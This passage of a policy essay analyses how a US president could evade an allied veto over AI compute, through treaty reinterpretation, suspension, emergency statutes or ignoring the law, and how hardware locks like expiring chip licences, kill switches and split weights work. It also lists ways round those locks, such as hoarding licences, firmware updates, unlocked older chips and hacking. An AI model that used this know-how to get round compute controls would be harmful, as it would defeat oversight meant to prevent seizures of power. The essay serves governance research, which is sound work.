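If the armed forces wanted to use the machines, a president might also argue that the statute interferes with his role as commander in chief. Companies might object that it hands part of Congress's lawmaking power to foreign governments. That objection would be weaker if Congress itself defined the uses that need a licence and let the allies decide only whether to approve each application.

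After an exit, the allies would also no longer owe the United States any cooperation under the agreement, but American law would still require their signatures. An ally angry about the withdrawal could refuse every licence and shut down data centres for reasons unrelated to a coup, which would give Congress a good reason to repeal the law. The law's drafters might prevent this by limiting the grounds for refusal, but every such limit also gives a president something to dispute.

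Congress should pass the licence law when it approves the agreement. After Carter ended the Taiwan treaty, Congress preserved part of the relationship through the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for continued arms supplies to the island. Carter was willing to sign that law, but a president who had just escaped a compute veto would be very unlikely to sign one restoring it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If the law is already in place, the president has to find majorities in Congress to repeal it.

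The law would still be hard to enforce, because the Justice Department might not prosecute and the president could pardon a company's managers. Congress could reduce this risk by letting private plaintiffs sue for large damages, which a presidential pardon does not cancel. A company would then have to weigh the president's assurances against a debt that might outlast his time in office. But damages only punish unlicensed computing after it has happened.

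## Escaping the veto without leaving the agreement

Even a complete ban on withdrawal would leave a president other ways to escape the veto. He could reinterpret the agreement, suspend it, neglect it, ask Congress to override it, or order companies to act as if it did not exist. A law copied from Section 1250A would also forbid suspension, but it would not prevent the others.

### Reading the treaty differently

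In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a national defence against nuclear missiles, soon nicknamed Star Wars. The ABM Treaty banned developing and testing the space-based systems he had in mind. Reagan stayed in the treaty, but on 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced in a television interview that it allowed full-scale testing of systems based on new technologies. The executive branch had told Congress the opposite for thirteen years.

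The new reading came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. *The Treaty Power*, by Biden and Ritch, describes how he defended it. This is one side's account, since Biden, then a senator, led part of the opposition and Ritch worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Sofaer relied on classified American memoranda from the negotiations, which in his view showed that the Soviet Union had never agreed to ban tests of systems using "other physical principles". At first he also said that officials' testimony to the Senate in 1972 supported him. When senators showed that it did not, he blamed young lawyers on his staff. He then argued that, under the Constitution, what the executive had told the Senate about a treaty would bind a president only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it in consenting.

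Biden and Ritch reply that hardly any statement could pass this test, because nobody can prove what motivated a hundred senators. They add that the test would give the least protection to the points everyone had agreed on, since senators do not attach formal conditions about things nobody disputes.

The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended the broad reading, arguing that the treaty's text and history justified it and that it would make research faster and cheaper. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Threat to Stall Nuclear Treaty Called Political*, Republican Senator Arlen Specter considered the question open and thought it unreasonable to tie the United States to the narrow reading because of a domestic quarrel.

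Many European members of NATO objected to the broad reading. In October 1985, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would follow the narrow reading in practice, but insisted that the broad one was justified, as the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* recounts. Congress then made this restraint compulsory. In 1987, Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin added an amendment to the defence bill that blocked any test permitted only by the broad reading. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it attached the condition on interpretation that the Reagan administration called unconstitutional. The condition required the United States to follow the understanding of the treaty that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented. The United States could change that understanding only through a new treaty approved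 by the Senate or a statute.

A compute agreement would leave more room for such disputes. MacAskill's draft gives the allies a say over when to deploy a model. A president might argue that "deployment" means only public release, so the government may use the model for military planning without asking them. If the agreement required consent for training runs above a certain size, he might split one run into several. He might also claim that the agreement doesn't cover training methods invented after the signing, much as Sofaer claimed for new missile defences. The Office of Legal Counsel could approve any of these readings in an opinion, and the allies might not learn of it until months later.

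The 1987 remedy would work less well for compute because the missile systems needed money from Congress and were years from completion, whereas a president who reads the veto narrowly could run a finished model immediately. The drafters could reduce this danger by requiring consent for every large use of compute except those on a short list, so that unforeseen uses would also need approval. The Senate could also record even the meanings that seem obvious, such as that "deployment" includes the government's own use.

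### Suspension and accusations of breach

A president can also stay in the agreement but suspend its obligations, as Trump did with the INF Treaty during its last six months. For this, Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires a material breach by another party, which means a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Refusing consent would not be a breach if the treaty gave the ally an unconditional right to refuse. An ally would probably be in breach if it secretly trained its own frontier model, because members of MacAskill's project give up such training.

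The president would gain little by suspending the agreement towards that one ally, because decrypting the weights would still take six of the nine founders and he would have lost a possible supporter. To escape the veto, he would have to suspend the agreement towards all of them, which Article 60 makes much harder. Article 62, on changed circumstances, permits suspension on the same strict terms as withdrawal.

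The Convention also bars a president from relying on changed circumstances that resulted from his own country's breach, such as an emergency brought on by unapproved training. Article 61 excuses a state when something indispensable to the treaty has been permanently destroyed, but not when that state's own breach caused the loss, so destroying the equipment that holds the allies' keys would not end the duty to obtain their consent. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach and carries on as though the treaty were in force can lose the right to invoke that breach, so a president could not safely save an old one to invoke later.

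The president, however, is the first to judge whether he has met these conditions. Articles 65 to 67 require him to notify the other parties in writing, give his reasons and wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without one, any of them can ask the UN secretary-general to start conciliation, which produces only recommendations. The International Court of Justice has automatic jurisdiction only in disputes over the few fundamental norms that no treaty may override. The United States, which never joined the Convention, could also deny that this timetable binds it.

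The Convention leaves the parties' own rules on breach and dispute settlement in place, so they can choose a better judge themselves. A compute agreement could keep the allies' veto in force until an arbitration panel has ruled on the alleged breach, and require the panel to rule within weeks. That wouldn't restrain a president who rejected the panel, but he could no longer claim that the agreement allowed him to decide alone.

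### Hollowing out the agreement

A government can neglect an agreement without a legal theory to justify it. In April 2026, while Trump was threatening to leave NATO, the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) argued that his power to withdraw was in important ways beside the point. The alliance works because its members and its enemies believe that the members will act if one is attacked. A president can destroy that belief by saying he will not honour the commitment. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that daily doubts about a country's commitment would empty the alliance of its substance.

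The Week's *Trump probably can't quit NATO but he can wreck it* lists quieter methods, none of which Section 1250A prevents. A president could move some of the 84,000 American troops in Europe to countries he considers more helpful, or bring them home. He could also stop paying for NATO operations, skip summits and leave unfilled the post of Supreme Allied Commander Europe, which by tradition goes to an American.

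A compute veto is harder to undermine through inaction than NATO is. NATO depends on the United States acting in a crisis, so American inaction is enough to ruin it. A veto restricts what the United States can do, so a president who stays away from every meeting must still obtain the allies' signatures if the chips require them. Inaction is a greater threat to the parts of the agreement that need steady American cooperation, such as reporting what runs in US data centres, admitting allied inspectors and paying for the joint equipment.

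Of these, the usage reports matter most, because an ally with a kill switch will use it only if it knows that something is wrong. A president who stopped sending the reports, perhaps blaming a technical fault, would leave the switch in place but nearly useless. The agreement could discourage this by treating a missing report as sufficient reason to withhold the next signature. With a kill switch, the allies would have to decide how to respond, and most governments would not dare to shut down an American data centre over a late report. A president could also let the joint project run short of money while federal agencies built up computing elsewhere.

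### Overriding the treaty at home

American courts rank treaties and federal statutes equally and apply whichever is later when the two conflict. Biden and Ritch, who defend the Senate's treaty power, accept that a president must obey the later statute. This lets Congress break a treaty without ending it. In 1880 the United States agreed with China that Chinese labourers already in the country could come and go freely. In 1888 Congress barred those who had left from returning, and officials in San Francisco turned away Chae Chan Ping, who had left with a certificate entitling him to return. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld the statute while conceding that it broke the treaty.

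Even if 67 senators had approved a compute treaty, Congress could end its force in US law by passing a statute with ordinary majorities in both houses and the president's signature. One paragraph in a defence bill would be enough, but the wording would have to be clear because courts try to read statutes in a way that avoids conflict with treaties. The United States would formally remain a party to the treaty, and its allies would keep their rights under international law.

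Many treaty duties have no force in American courts. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) arose after the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. One of the men, José Ernesto Medellín, was on death row in Texas, and President George W. Bush instructed the state courts to comply with the ruling. The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the ruling bound the country internationally but was not law that American judges could enforce, because the treaties behind it were promises between governments and Congress had passed no statute to carry them out. Bush could not make the ruling enforceable by his own order, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

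American courts probably could not enforce an allied veto written as a promise between governments either. A data centre operator that ran a forbidden job at the president's request would break no American law. The ruling against Bush also means that a president who supported the veto could not bind companies to it by decree. A licence law passed by Congress would give judges a rule to enforce.

### Emergency orders to companies

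A president who lacks the votes in Congress may look for authority in older emergency statutes. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that Title I lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, which it does regularly. The government can also make companies accept contracts, and it can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since that war, so its limits are largely untested.

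In February 2026 the Trump administration came close to testing the Act on an AI company. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act unless the company gave way by that Friday, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). That day the administration apparently dropped the threat and instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government. A writer in Lawfare thought these steps had serious legal problems of their own. The switch left open how far the Act applies to AI.

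Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on whether the government asks for something a company already makes. Claude without its contractual limits might count as the same product on different terms. But a Claude retrained to drop its safety restrictions looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government demand one.

On this reasoning, a president could probably use the Act to reach a data centre, because many data centres sell computing time and the word "facilities" fits them well. He would have more trouble ordering a chip company to write software that ignores the allies' licences, because the company has never offered such software. The FBI tried something similar when it asked courts to make Apple help unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio,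 2024) recounts that in the San Bernardino case, the FBI hired an outsider to break into the phone before the court could hear the dispute. A president with good enough hackers might likewise be able to bypass the licences without the chip company's help.

An American firm that kept keys for the allies would be in a weak position because it already issues signatures, so the government could describe an unapproved signature as the firm's usual service on different terms. The allies would do better to keep the keys in their own countries, since the Act gives the president no power to compel a foreign government.

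To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president may then block, compel or void dealings in property, but only property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. A data centre owned and used entirely by Americans would normally fall outside the Act. An allied veto might bring it inside, because the ally's stake in the joint project, and arguably its key, would be a foreign interest. The president could then call the ally's refusal a threat and forbid American companies to act on it. That would be a bold reading of the statute, and the president would have to explain how a friendly government threatened the country by using a right the agreement gave it.

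In 2025, Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner regardless of existing trade agreements, overriding American promises without withdrawing from any agreement. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The decision leaves in place the powers to block and compel, which are the ones a president would want for compute.

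Three of the six, including Chief Justice Roberts, added that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress before claiming such major powers, even in an emergency. The other three found it unnecessary to rely on that requirement, and the dissenters would have relaxed it in foreign affairs. A data centre owner could cite Roberts's reasoning but could not count on a majority for it. The owner might also have to wait for a ruling. The government collected the broadest tariffs for more than ten months before the Court ruled, even though the justices had agreed to expedite the case.

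Both emergency statutes are older than any compute agreement, so a licence law passed with the agreement should prevail over them if they conflict. But renewing the Defense Production Act could make it unclear which law is later. Congress had extended the Act through September 2026, and the administration was still using it to fund energy projects in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). This spending does not show that the power to compel companies had been renewed. To avoid doubt, the licence law should provide expressly that no emergency order can replace an allied signature. It should also override Section 707 of the Act, which protects companies from damages for obeying an order even if a court later finds the order invalid. Otherwise a single order might defeat the private lawsuits meant to deter unlicensed computing.

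### If the leader ignores the law

All these routes suit a president who wants at least the appearance of legality. The main objection to any legal lock is that a leader ready to seize power may not care about appearing to follow the law. Someone prepared to impose martial law is unlikely to stop because a treaty requires six signatures, so the lock would fail in the case the allies wanted it for.

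But such a leader still needs other people to carry out his orders, at least until AI can replace them, and some of those people care whether an order is lawful. William Sims, a State Department lawyer, resigned over the ABM reinterpretation and later testified to the Senate about it. Apple fought the FBI in court, and Anthropic resisted the Pentagon. The European allies could object to the reinterpretation in 1985 because McFarlane had announced it on television, and Shultz made concessions within weeks.

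This evidence is encouraging but limited. Everyone involved lived under a working constitution, where those who refused might lose a job or a contract but not their lives. Sims's resignation did not by itself change the policy, and the administration retaliated against Anthropic. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone changed a company's behaviour. Rozenshtein also expected that Anthropic, facing criminal penalties, would most likely obey a formal order under protest and ask a judge for quick relief. For a compute veto, obeying under protest would mean running the forbidden job.

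Much therefore depends on how plausible the president's legal justification is. An engineer who receives a Justice Department opinion and an emergency order can tell himself that the request is lawful, and he may be right. If Congress has ruled out both by statute, he and his employer's lawyers know that he is being asked to break the law. Closing the lawful routes helps even against a leader who despises the law, because he can no longer present a seizure of power as a dispute over legal interpretation.

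An open breach would also warn soldiers, legislators and allies while they could still react. The allies could refuse further signatures or stop the machines in their own countries. Another reason to insist on regular reports about what the data centres are running is that a secret breach would give no warning.

The reply to the objection weakens as AI takes over more of the work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this danger. A legal lock is therefore most useful before the first large unapproved run, while the president still depends on engineers he did not choose, working in buildings he does not own. After that run, he may no longer need the people whom the law could have persuaded.

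## Technical vetoes that keep working after withdrawal

Allies can also hold a veto through the chips themselves. If a chip needs a signature that only the allies can produce, a notice of withdrawal may end the president's duty to ask for it, but the chip will still stop working without it. The value of this veto depends on how hard the signature requirement is to bypass and on what the chips do when the allies do nothing.

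### Three designs and their defaults

A kill switch works only if an allied government learns that a data centre is doing something forbidden, its leaders decide to act, and their signal reaches the machines. If any step fails, the machines keep running. The signal is the weakest point once a president has loyal staff in the building, because they can disconnect the data centre from the outside world. Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. MacAskill's plan for Forethought relies on kill switches in case the United States takes full control of the data centres, but that is when it could disconnect them most easily.

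Withdrawal also changes the legal position of an ally that uses the switch. While the agreement is in force, the United States has consented to the shutdown. After withdrawal, a command from London that halts machines in Texas would arguably be an intrusion, and a president would call it a cyberattack. Allied leaders would therefore have more reason to hesitate than they did before.

A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless someone renews the licence. An ally can therefore block the computing by no longer signing renewals, which requires neither a working cable nor access to the building. The ally is also in a better legal position after the other state withdraws, because it owes that state no further performance under the agreement.

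Split model weights also protect by default, since the model stays unreadable until enough founders cooperate. But they protect only that model, and a president with unrestricted chips could train another.

Running the model creates a further difficulty, because the computer has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls it may be able to copy them. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe one possible answer, model locking, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. The chips would encrypt the weights during training, and only authorised chips could decrypt and run them. They cite an estimate that the research would take one to five years, and warn that model locking does not stop the original developer from misusing the model internally. In a coup, the developer's own government may misuse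 it, so the chips that can run the locked model would also need expiring licences.

| Design | If the allies do nothing after an exit | What the president would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | The machines keep running | Nothing, unless an ally acts | He can cut off the signal |
| Expiring licence | The chips stop when their last licence runs out | New signatures, or a way round the lock | Chips without the lock |
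| Split weights | The encrypted model stays unreadable | Enough parts of the key, or an earlier decrypted copy | He can train a new model |

### Inside an expiring licence

Petrie proposes to build thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls something minor that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction. It works as follows:

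1. The block generates a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner passes this number to the authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns the result, which is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a matching public key. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to a stored allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block halts the circuits it controls.

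The one-time number prevents an operator from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches an earlier one at about 1 in 10^25, even after five years of licences for a million chips. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so restarting the chip does not help an operator who has no licence.

The many blocks are meant to reverse attackers' usual advantage of needing to succeed only once. To use one of these chips without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits they control, and then repeat this for each additional chip.

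The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie assumes four transistors per gate and rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. This is an estimate, and Petrie reports no prototype or test. He expects that fitting thousands of blocks into a chip could complicate its physical layout, and that the leading chip designers would have to do much of the work.

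The most useful feature for an allied veto is that the public keys are part of the chip's permanent circuitry. Petrie chose this to prevent anyone from setting the keys wrongly, by accident or on purpose. It also means that a president could not change the authoriser for existing chips. Even if he dismissed officials, pressured the manufacturer or signed a new agreement with more obliging partners, those chips would accept only signatures made with the original private keys. The private keys never enter the chip, so the allies can keep them in their own countries. Petrie suggests that a quorum should control them, so that no single government or thief could issue licences. He leaves open who the authorisers should be, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement.

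Nobody can remove an ally's key from the chips, even if that ally later becomes hostile. Some cryptographic schemes let key-holders redistribute shares of a private key to new members without changing the public key. That would help only if enough existing members cooperated and the old members destroyed their shares.

### Locks with adjustable rules

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a more adaptable lock. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that handles everything going in and out. Rules in the processor's firmware, its built-in software, might require a licence only for computations above a certain size, or require model weights to stay encrypted except on approved devices. The allies could then permit a hospital's work and refuse a large training run, whereas Petrie's basic block is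 either on or off. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

A quorum would have to sign every rule change. The processor would also block the chip unless it received regular updates, for example every three months, so permission to use the chip would expire here too. To keep the quorum from imposing ever harsher rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together.

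This fallback is a reasonable protection for owners, but it would seriously weaken an allied veto. After an exit, the president could switch every chip to the basic rules without anyone's signature. A limit on cluster size would make it harder to train a large new model, but he might still run many copies of a finished one at the same time. Supporters of a veto would have to leave out the fallback or keep the weights locked under it.

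In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but unsure how secure it could be, and they expected the research to take several years. They were building a demonstration unit from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 and did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

A less secure lock could be ready sooner. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that firmware updates could add licensing to existing chips within about a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. They cite Intel as a precedent because it lets customers activate extra features of its Xeon processors after purchase.

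Firmware is also easier for a president to change by pressuring chip companies. These companies routinely issue firmware updates, and the most important of them are American. An update without the licence check would be closer to a company's usual product than a redesigned chip would be, which might strengthen the president's case for ordering it under the Defense Production Act. An update could not change keys built into Petrie's circuits.

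### A timeline for an exit

Suppose the agreement requires six months' notice, or 182 days, and each licence lasts seven days. The president renews every licence and gives notice the same day, and the allies then stop signing. The last chips stop on day 7, 175 days before the United States legally leaves. To keep them running until then, he would need 25 more renewals. These figures depend heavily on the licence length.

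| Licence length | Last chips stop | Time before the legal exit | Renewals needed to run until the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Day 1 | 181 days | 181 |
| 7 days | Day 7 | 175 days | 25 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 152 days | 6 |
| 91 days | Day 91 | 91 days | 1 |
| 365 days | Day 365 | None; they run for 183 days after it | 0 |

A one-year licence would be useless here because it outlasts the notice period. A 91-day licence would still give a leader who already has a finished model a long time to act. The licence has to be shorter than the time he needs to do irreversible harm, and nobody knows how long that is. Even a week may be too long if the model is ready and the plan needs only a few days of computing.

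The table treats a licence as a period of time, but Petrie's blocks count operations. A seven-day licence would therefore last seven days at full speed, or fourteen at half speed. Petrie does not specify a limit on the stored allowance, so a president planning a withdrawal might leave chips idle for a few weeks, collect licences as usual and begin the notice period with a large reserve. The chip's designers could prevent this by capping the stored allowance at one licence's worth.

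The allies may stop signing on day 0 only if their promises allow it. The agreement stays in force during the notice period, and giving proper notice does not breach it. If every ally has an unconditional right to refuse, they can all stop at once. But if they have promised to renew licences for ordinary work unless they have a specified reason not to, stopping merely because the president gave notice would breach the agreement and might give him grounds to suspend it under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. They would then have to keep signing for ordinary work until day 182, and a licence signed that day would run until day 189.

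If the default twelve-month notice period applied, as it might to MacAskill's draft, allies bound in this way would have to provide weekly signatures for about a year to a government that had announced it was leaving. The drafters could avoid this by letting allies refuse on the ground of a withdrawal notice alone, and by forbidding licences that run past the exit date.

Even allies with a clear right to refuse might not use it. Stopping every licensed chip in the United States within a week would also disrupt businesses and public services that had nothing to do with the president's plans, which makes the threat hard to believe. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage from a stolen key. Separate keys would also let allies stop the largest AI clusters while leaving other machines running. He leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future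 work.

The default also depends on how the allies sign. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that each need two licences a day, which comes to two billion signatures a day. No official could review these, so computers would have to sign automatically. But if an allied server keeps signing until a minister orders it to stop, the arrangement becomes a kill switch again, because the allies must act to block anything. The server's authority to sign should therefore lapse every few days unless the government renews it, which would preserve the default.

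### Old chips, new chips and physical custody

An agreement could not add Petrie's blocks to chips that already exist. New hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the old hardware takes even longer. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the blocks from a certain day on, the older chips would make up half of the total computing power after ten months and an eighth after thirty.

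Even as their share fell, the older chips would still provide as much computing as the whole world had on the day the rule began, until they wore out or someone removed them. This could be more than enough to run a finished model. An agreement would therefore have to register the old chips in large data centres and either retire them or put them under the weaker firmware lock. Otherwise a president might move decrypted weights to the old machines and ignore the new ones.

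A factory could also make new chips without the blocks. Whether a president could obtain enough of them depends largely on foreign manufacturers.

The hardest opponent to stop is a state that holds the chips. Petrie designed his blocks mainly against a private group with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips in secret. He treats a government that has physical access and works openly as a more ambitious case, and notes that it may have been involved in designing and making the chips. A US president would fit that description well, because the data centres would be on US territory, many of the designers would work for American companies, and after a withdrawal he would have little reason to hide the attempt.

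No one knows how long the lock would hold against the president. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks on every chip, so the work should grow with the number of chips. A flaw common to all the blocks would remove much of this protection, which is why Petrie recommends putting several different designs on the same chip. The allies would also have to check the designs and take apart a sample of finished chips, because someone could hide a bypass during manufacture. They would need to do this before American data centres installed the chips, while the president still had a reason to allow inspections.

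### The cost of depending on other people's keys

Permanent keys would hinder a president trying to get around the veto, but they would also make an accidental loss irreversible. If the key-holders lost the private keys, the chips would stop working for good because they would accept no replacements. Under a six-of-nine quorum, losing four key parts would be enough. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using specialised hardware to protect them, but each backup could also be stolen.

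Ordinary network failures are more likely than lost keys. A chip on a one-day licence would stop during a two-day outage, but one on a seven-day licence would probably keep running. Petrie therefore favours licences that last for days, and suggests satellite links or even couriers with storage devices as backups. Operators of the most secure sites may object to the traffic, because each licence request sends about 10 kilobytes of data out of a facility that is supposed to be sealed.

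War is the worst case, because an enemy could shut down American computing by destroying the signing centres or cutting their communications, without touching a US data centre. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to run anything vital on chips that depend on those centres. Exempting military machines would be the obvious compromise, but it would defeat much of the purpose, because those are the machines a president would most want for a coup.

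Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) rejects any remote controls in its chips, calling them a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 device that gave the US government a way to read encrypted messages, and in which researchers soon found basic flaws. Nvidia also points out that its processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

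Some of these objections apply less to an expiring licence. Nvidia objects particularly to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but the parties to an agreement could publish the whole design. Using thousands of blocks and dividing the signing key would also avoid a single point of failure. Limiting the rule to large data centres would exempt the scanners and the radar. But under any design, a veto would still mean that owners need someone else's permission to use their own machines.

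Each renewal also creates an opportunity for blackmail. In a trade dispute, a few allies could withhold their signatures until they got better terms. A president could threaten allies with tariffs or the loss of military protection whenever a licence came up for renewal. A larger quorum makes it harder for him to get enough signatures through threats, but it also lets a smaller group of allies stop the machines for selfish reasons. No quorum removes both dangers, so the drafters have to decide which is worse.

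### What chip makers and Congress had adopted by late 2026

By early December 2026, Nvidia and Congress had moved towards tracking chips, but neither had adopted a lock that would disable them. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data centre operators monitor and locate their chips. Operators could choose whether to install it, and it could not disable a chip, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026, while facing questions in Congress about smuggling to China, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software for government audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

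The main bill in Congress was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. It would require a way to verify the location of exported chips but not a kill switch, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* opposes the bill and objects that it would also order officials to assess whether chips need further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch.

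A bill in Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The industry's main association said in March 2026 that these requirements were untested and might prove unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who once designed chips as a physicist, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which appears in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States, which an allied veto would have to cover.

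Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In November 2026 he said he would propose operating licences for advanced processors the following year, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, Infobae reported. This comes closest to Petrie's design, although the US government would presumably be the authoriser.

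A licence system with only an American key could make a coup easier. If it covered chips at home as well as abroad, a president who controlled the key could shut down a rival company's computing, or an ally's, and keep his own running. Supporters of an allied veto would have to settle who holds the keys before the chips go into production. If the public keys are permanent, a later treaty could change the authoriser only on new chips.

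## Data centres abroad and chip supply as the cost of leaving

A president who holds the chips may eventually find a way round any lock on them. The allies could still penalise withdrawal by switching off data centres in their own countries and stopping the supply of new chips. These steps would not force the United States to keep its word, so they protect the veto only if a president expects them and cares about the loss.

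### Binding oneself and giving hostages

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why someone might want to face a penalty for breaking his own word. A company's "right" to be sued lets it make promises that others believe, and few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. Schelling also imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit a large sum if he pays more than a certain price. Once the seller knows about the bet, he has little hope of getting more. The bet doesn't work if the buyer can call it off, and a treaty that a president can leave with little penalty has the same weakness.

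The economist Oliver Williamson described in *Credible Commitments* (1983) how trading partners create losses of this kind by giving hostages, which are assets that one side forfeits if it walks away. He also saw that the holder might be tempted to keep the hostage, so the best hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder. Williamson gave the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and must send one abroad as a hostage. The king would do better to send the ugly one, because the holder would be less tempted to keep her.

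Britain might look for an excuse to seize an American data centre on its soil, because it has little large-scale AI compute of its own. If the data centre's chips ran only with expiring licences signed by six founders, Britain could not use them on its own, and the United States would have less reason to fear a seizure.

An American exit would also hurt the allies. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, they stop training their own frontier models, so they would be years behind if the United States left. The plan lists the threat to start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", among the allies' sources of bargaining power over the United States, but that threat loses much of its force once they join and give up frontier training.

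The theory also fits governments less well than house buyers, because Schelling's buyer binds himself, while a president who puts data centres abroad mostly binds his successors. A later president did not choose to offer those data centres as a hostage and may value them less.

### Where the compute is

Most of the data centres abroad that the United States would risk losing by leaving the treaty do not exist yet. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie study, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025, with 14 percent in China and less than 5 percent in the European Union.

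Newer figures suggest that the American share is rising. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks chips and data centres, estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch's yearly breakdown, as reported in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, puts the US share of new compute at 60 to 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

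The close allies have very little AI computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts US computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that of the other six G7 countries at 79,000 combined, less than a thirteenth as much. These totals are badly out of date, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of a single chip family, Google's TPUs, at the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. But nothing in the newer figures suggests that the allies have caught up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues know of no major AI chip cluster operating in Australia or South Korea, both founders in MacAskill's plan. The foreign sites in Epoch AI's data on the largest data centres are in China, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal, none of which is among the eight allied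 founders.

MacAskill's plan to put half the compute in allied countries would therefore be a large change, but it covers only the joint project's own data centres. Suppose the project owned 20 of every 100 units of compute worldwide, and the United States still hosted 72 percent of the rest. The United States would then host 10 of the project's units and about 58 others. If it left the treaty, it would lose access to the project's 10 units abroad but keep about 68 at home, which it could use without the treaty's limits on training.

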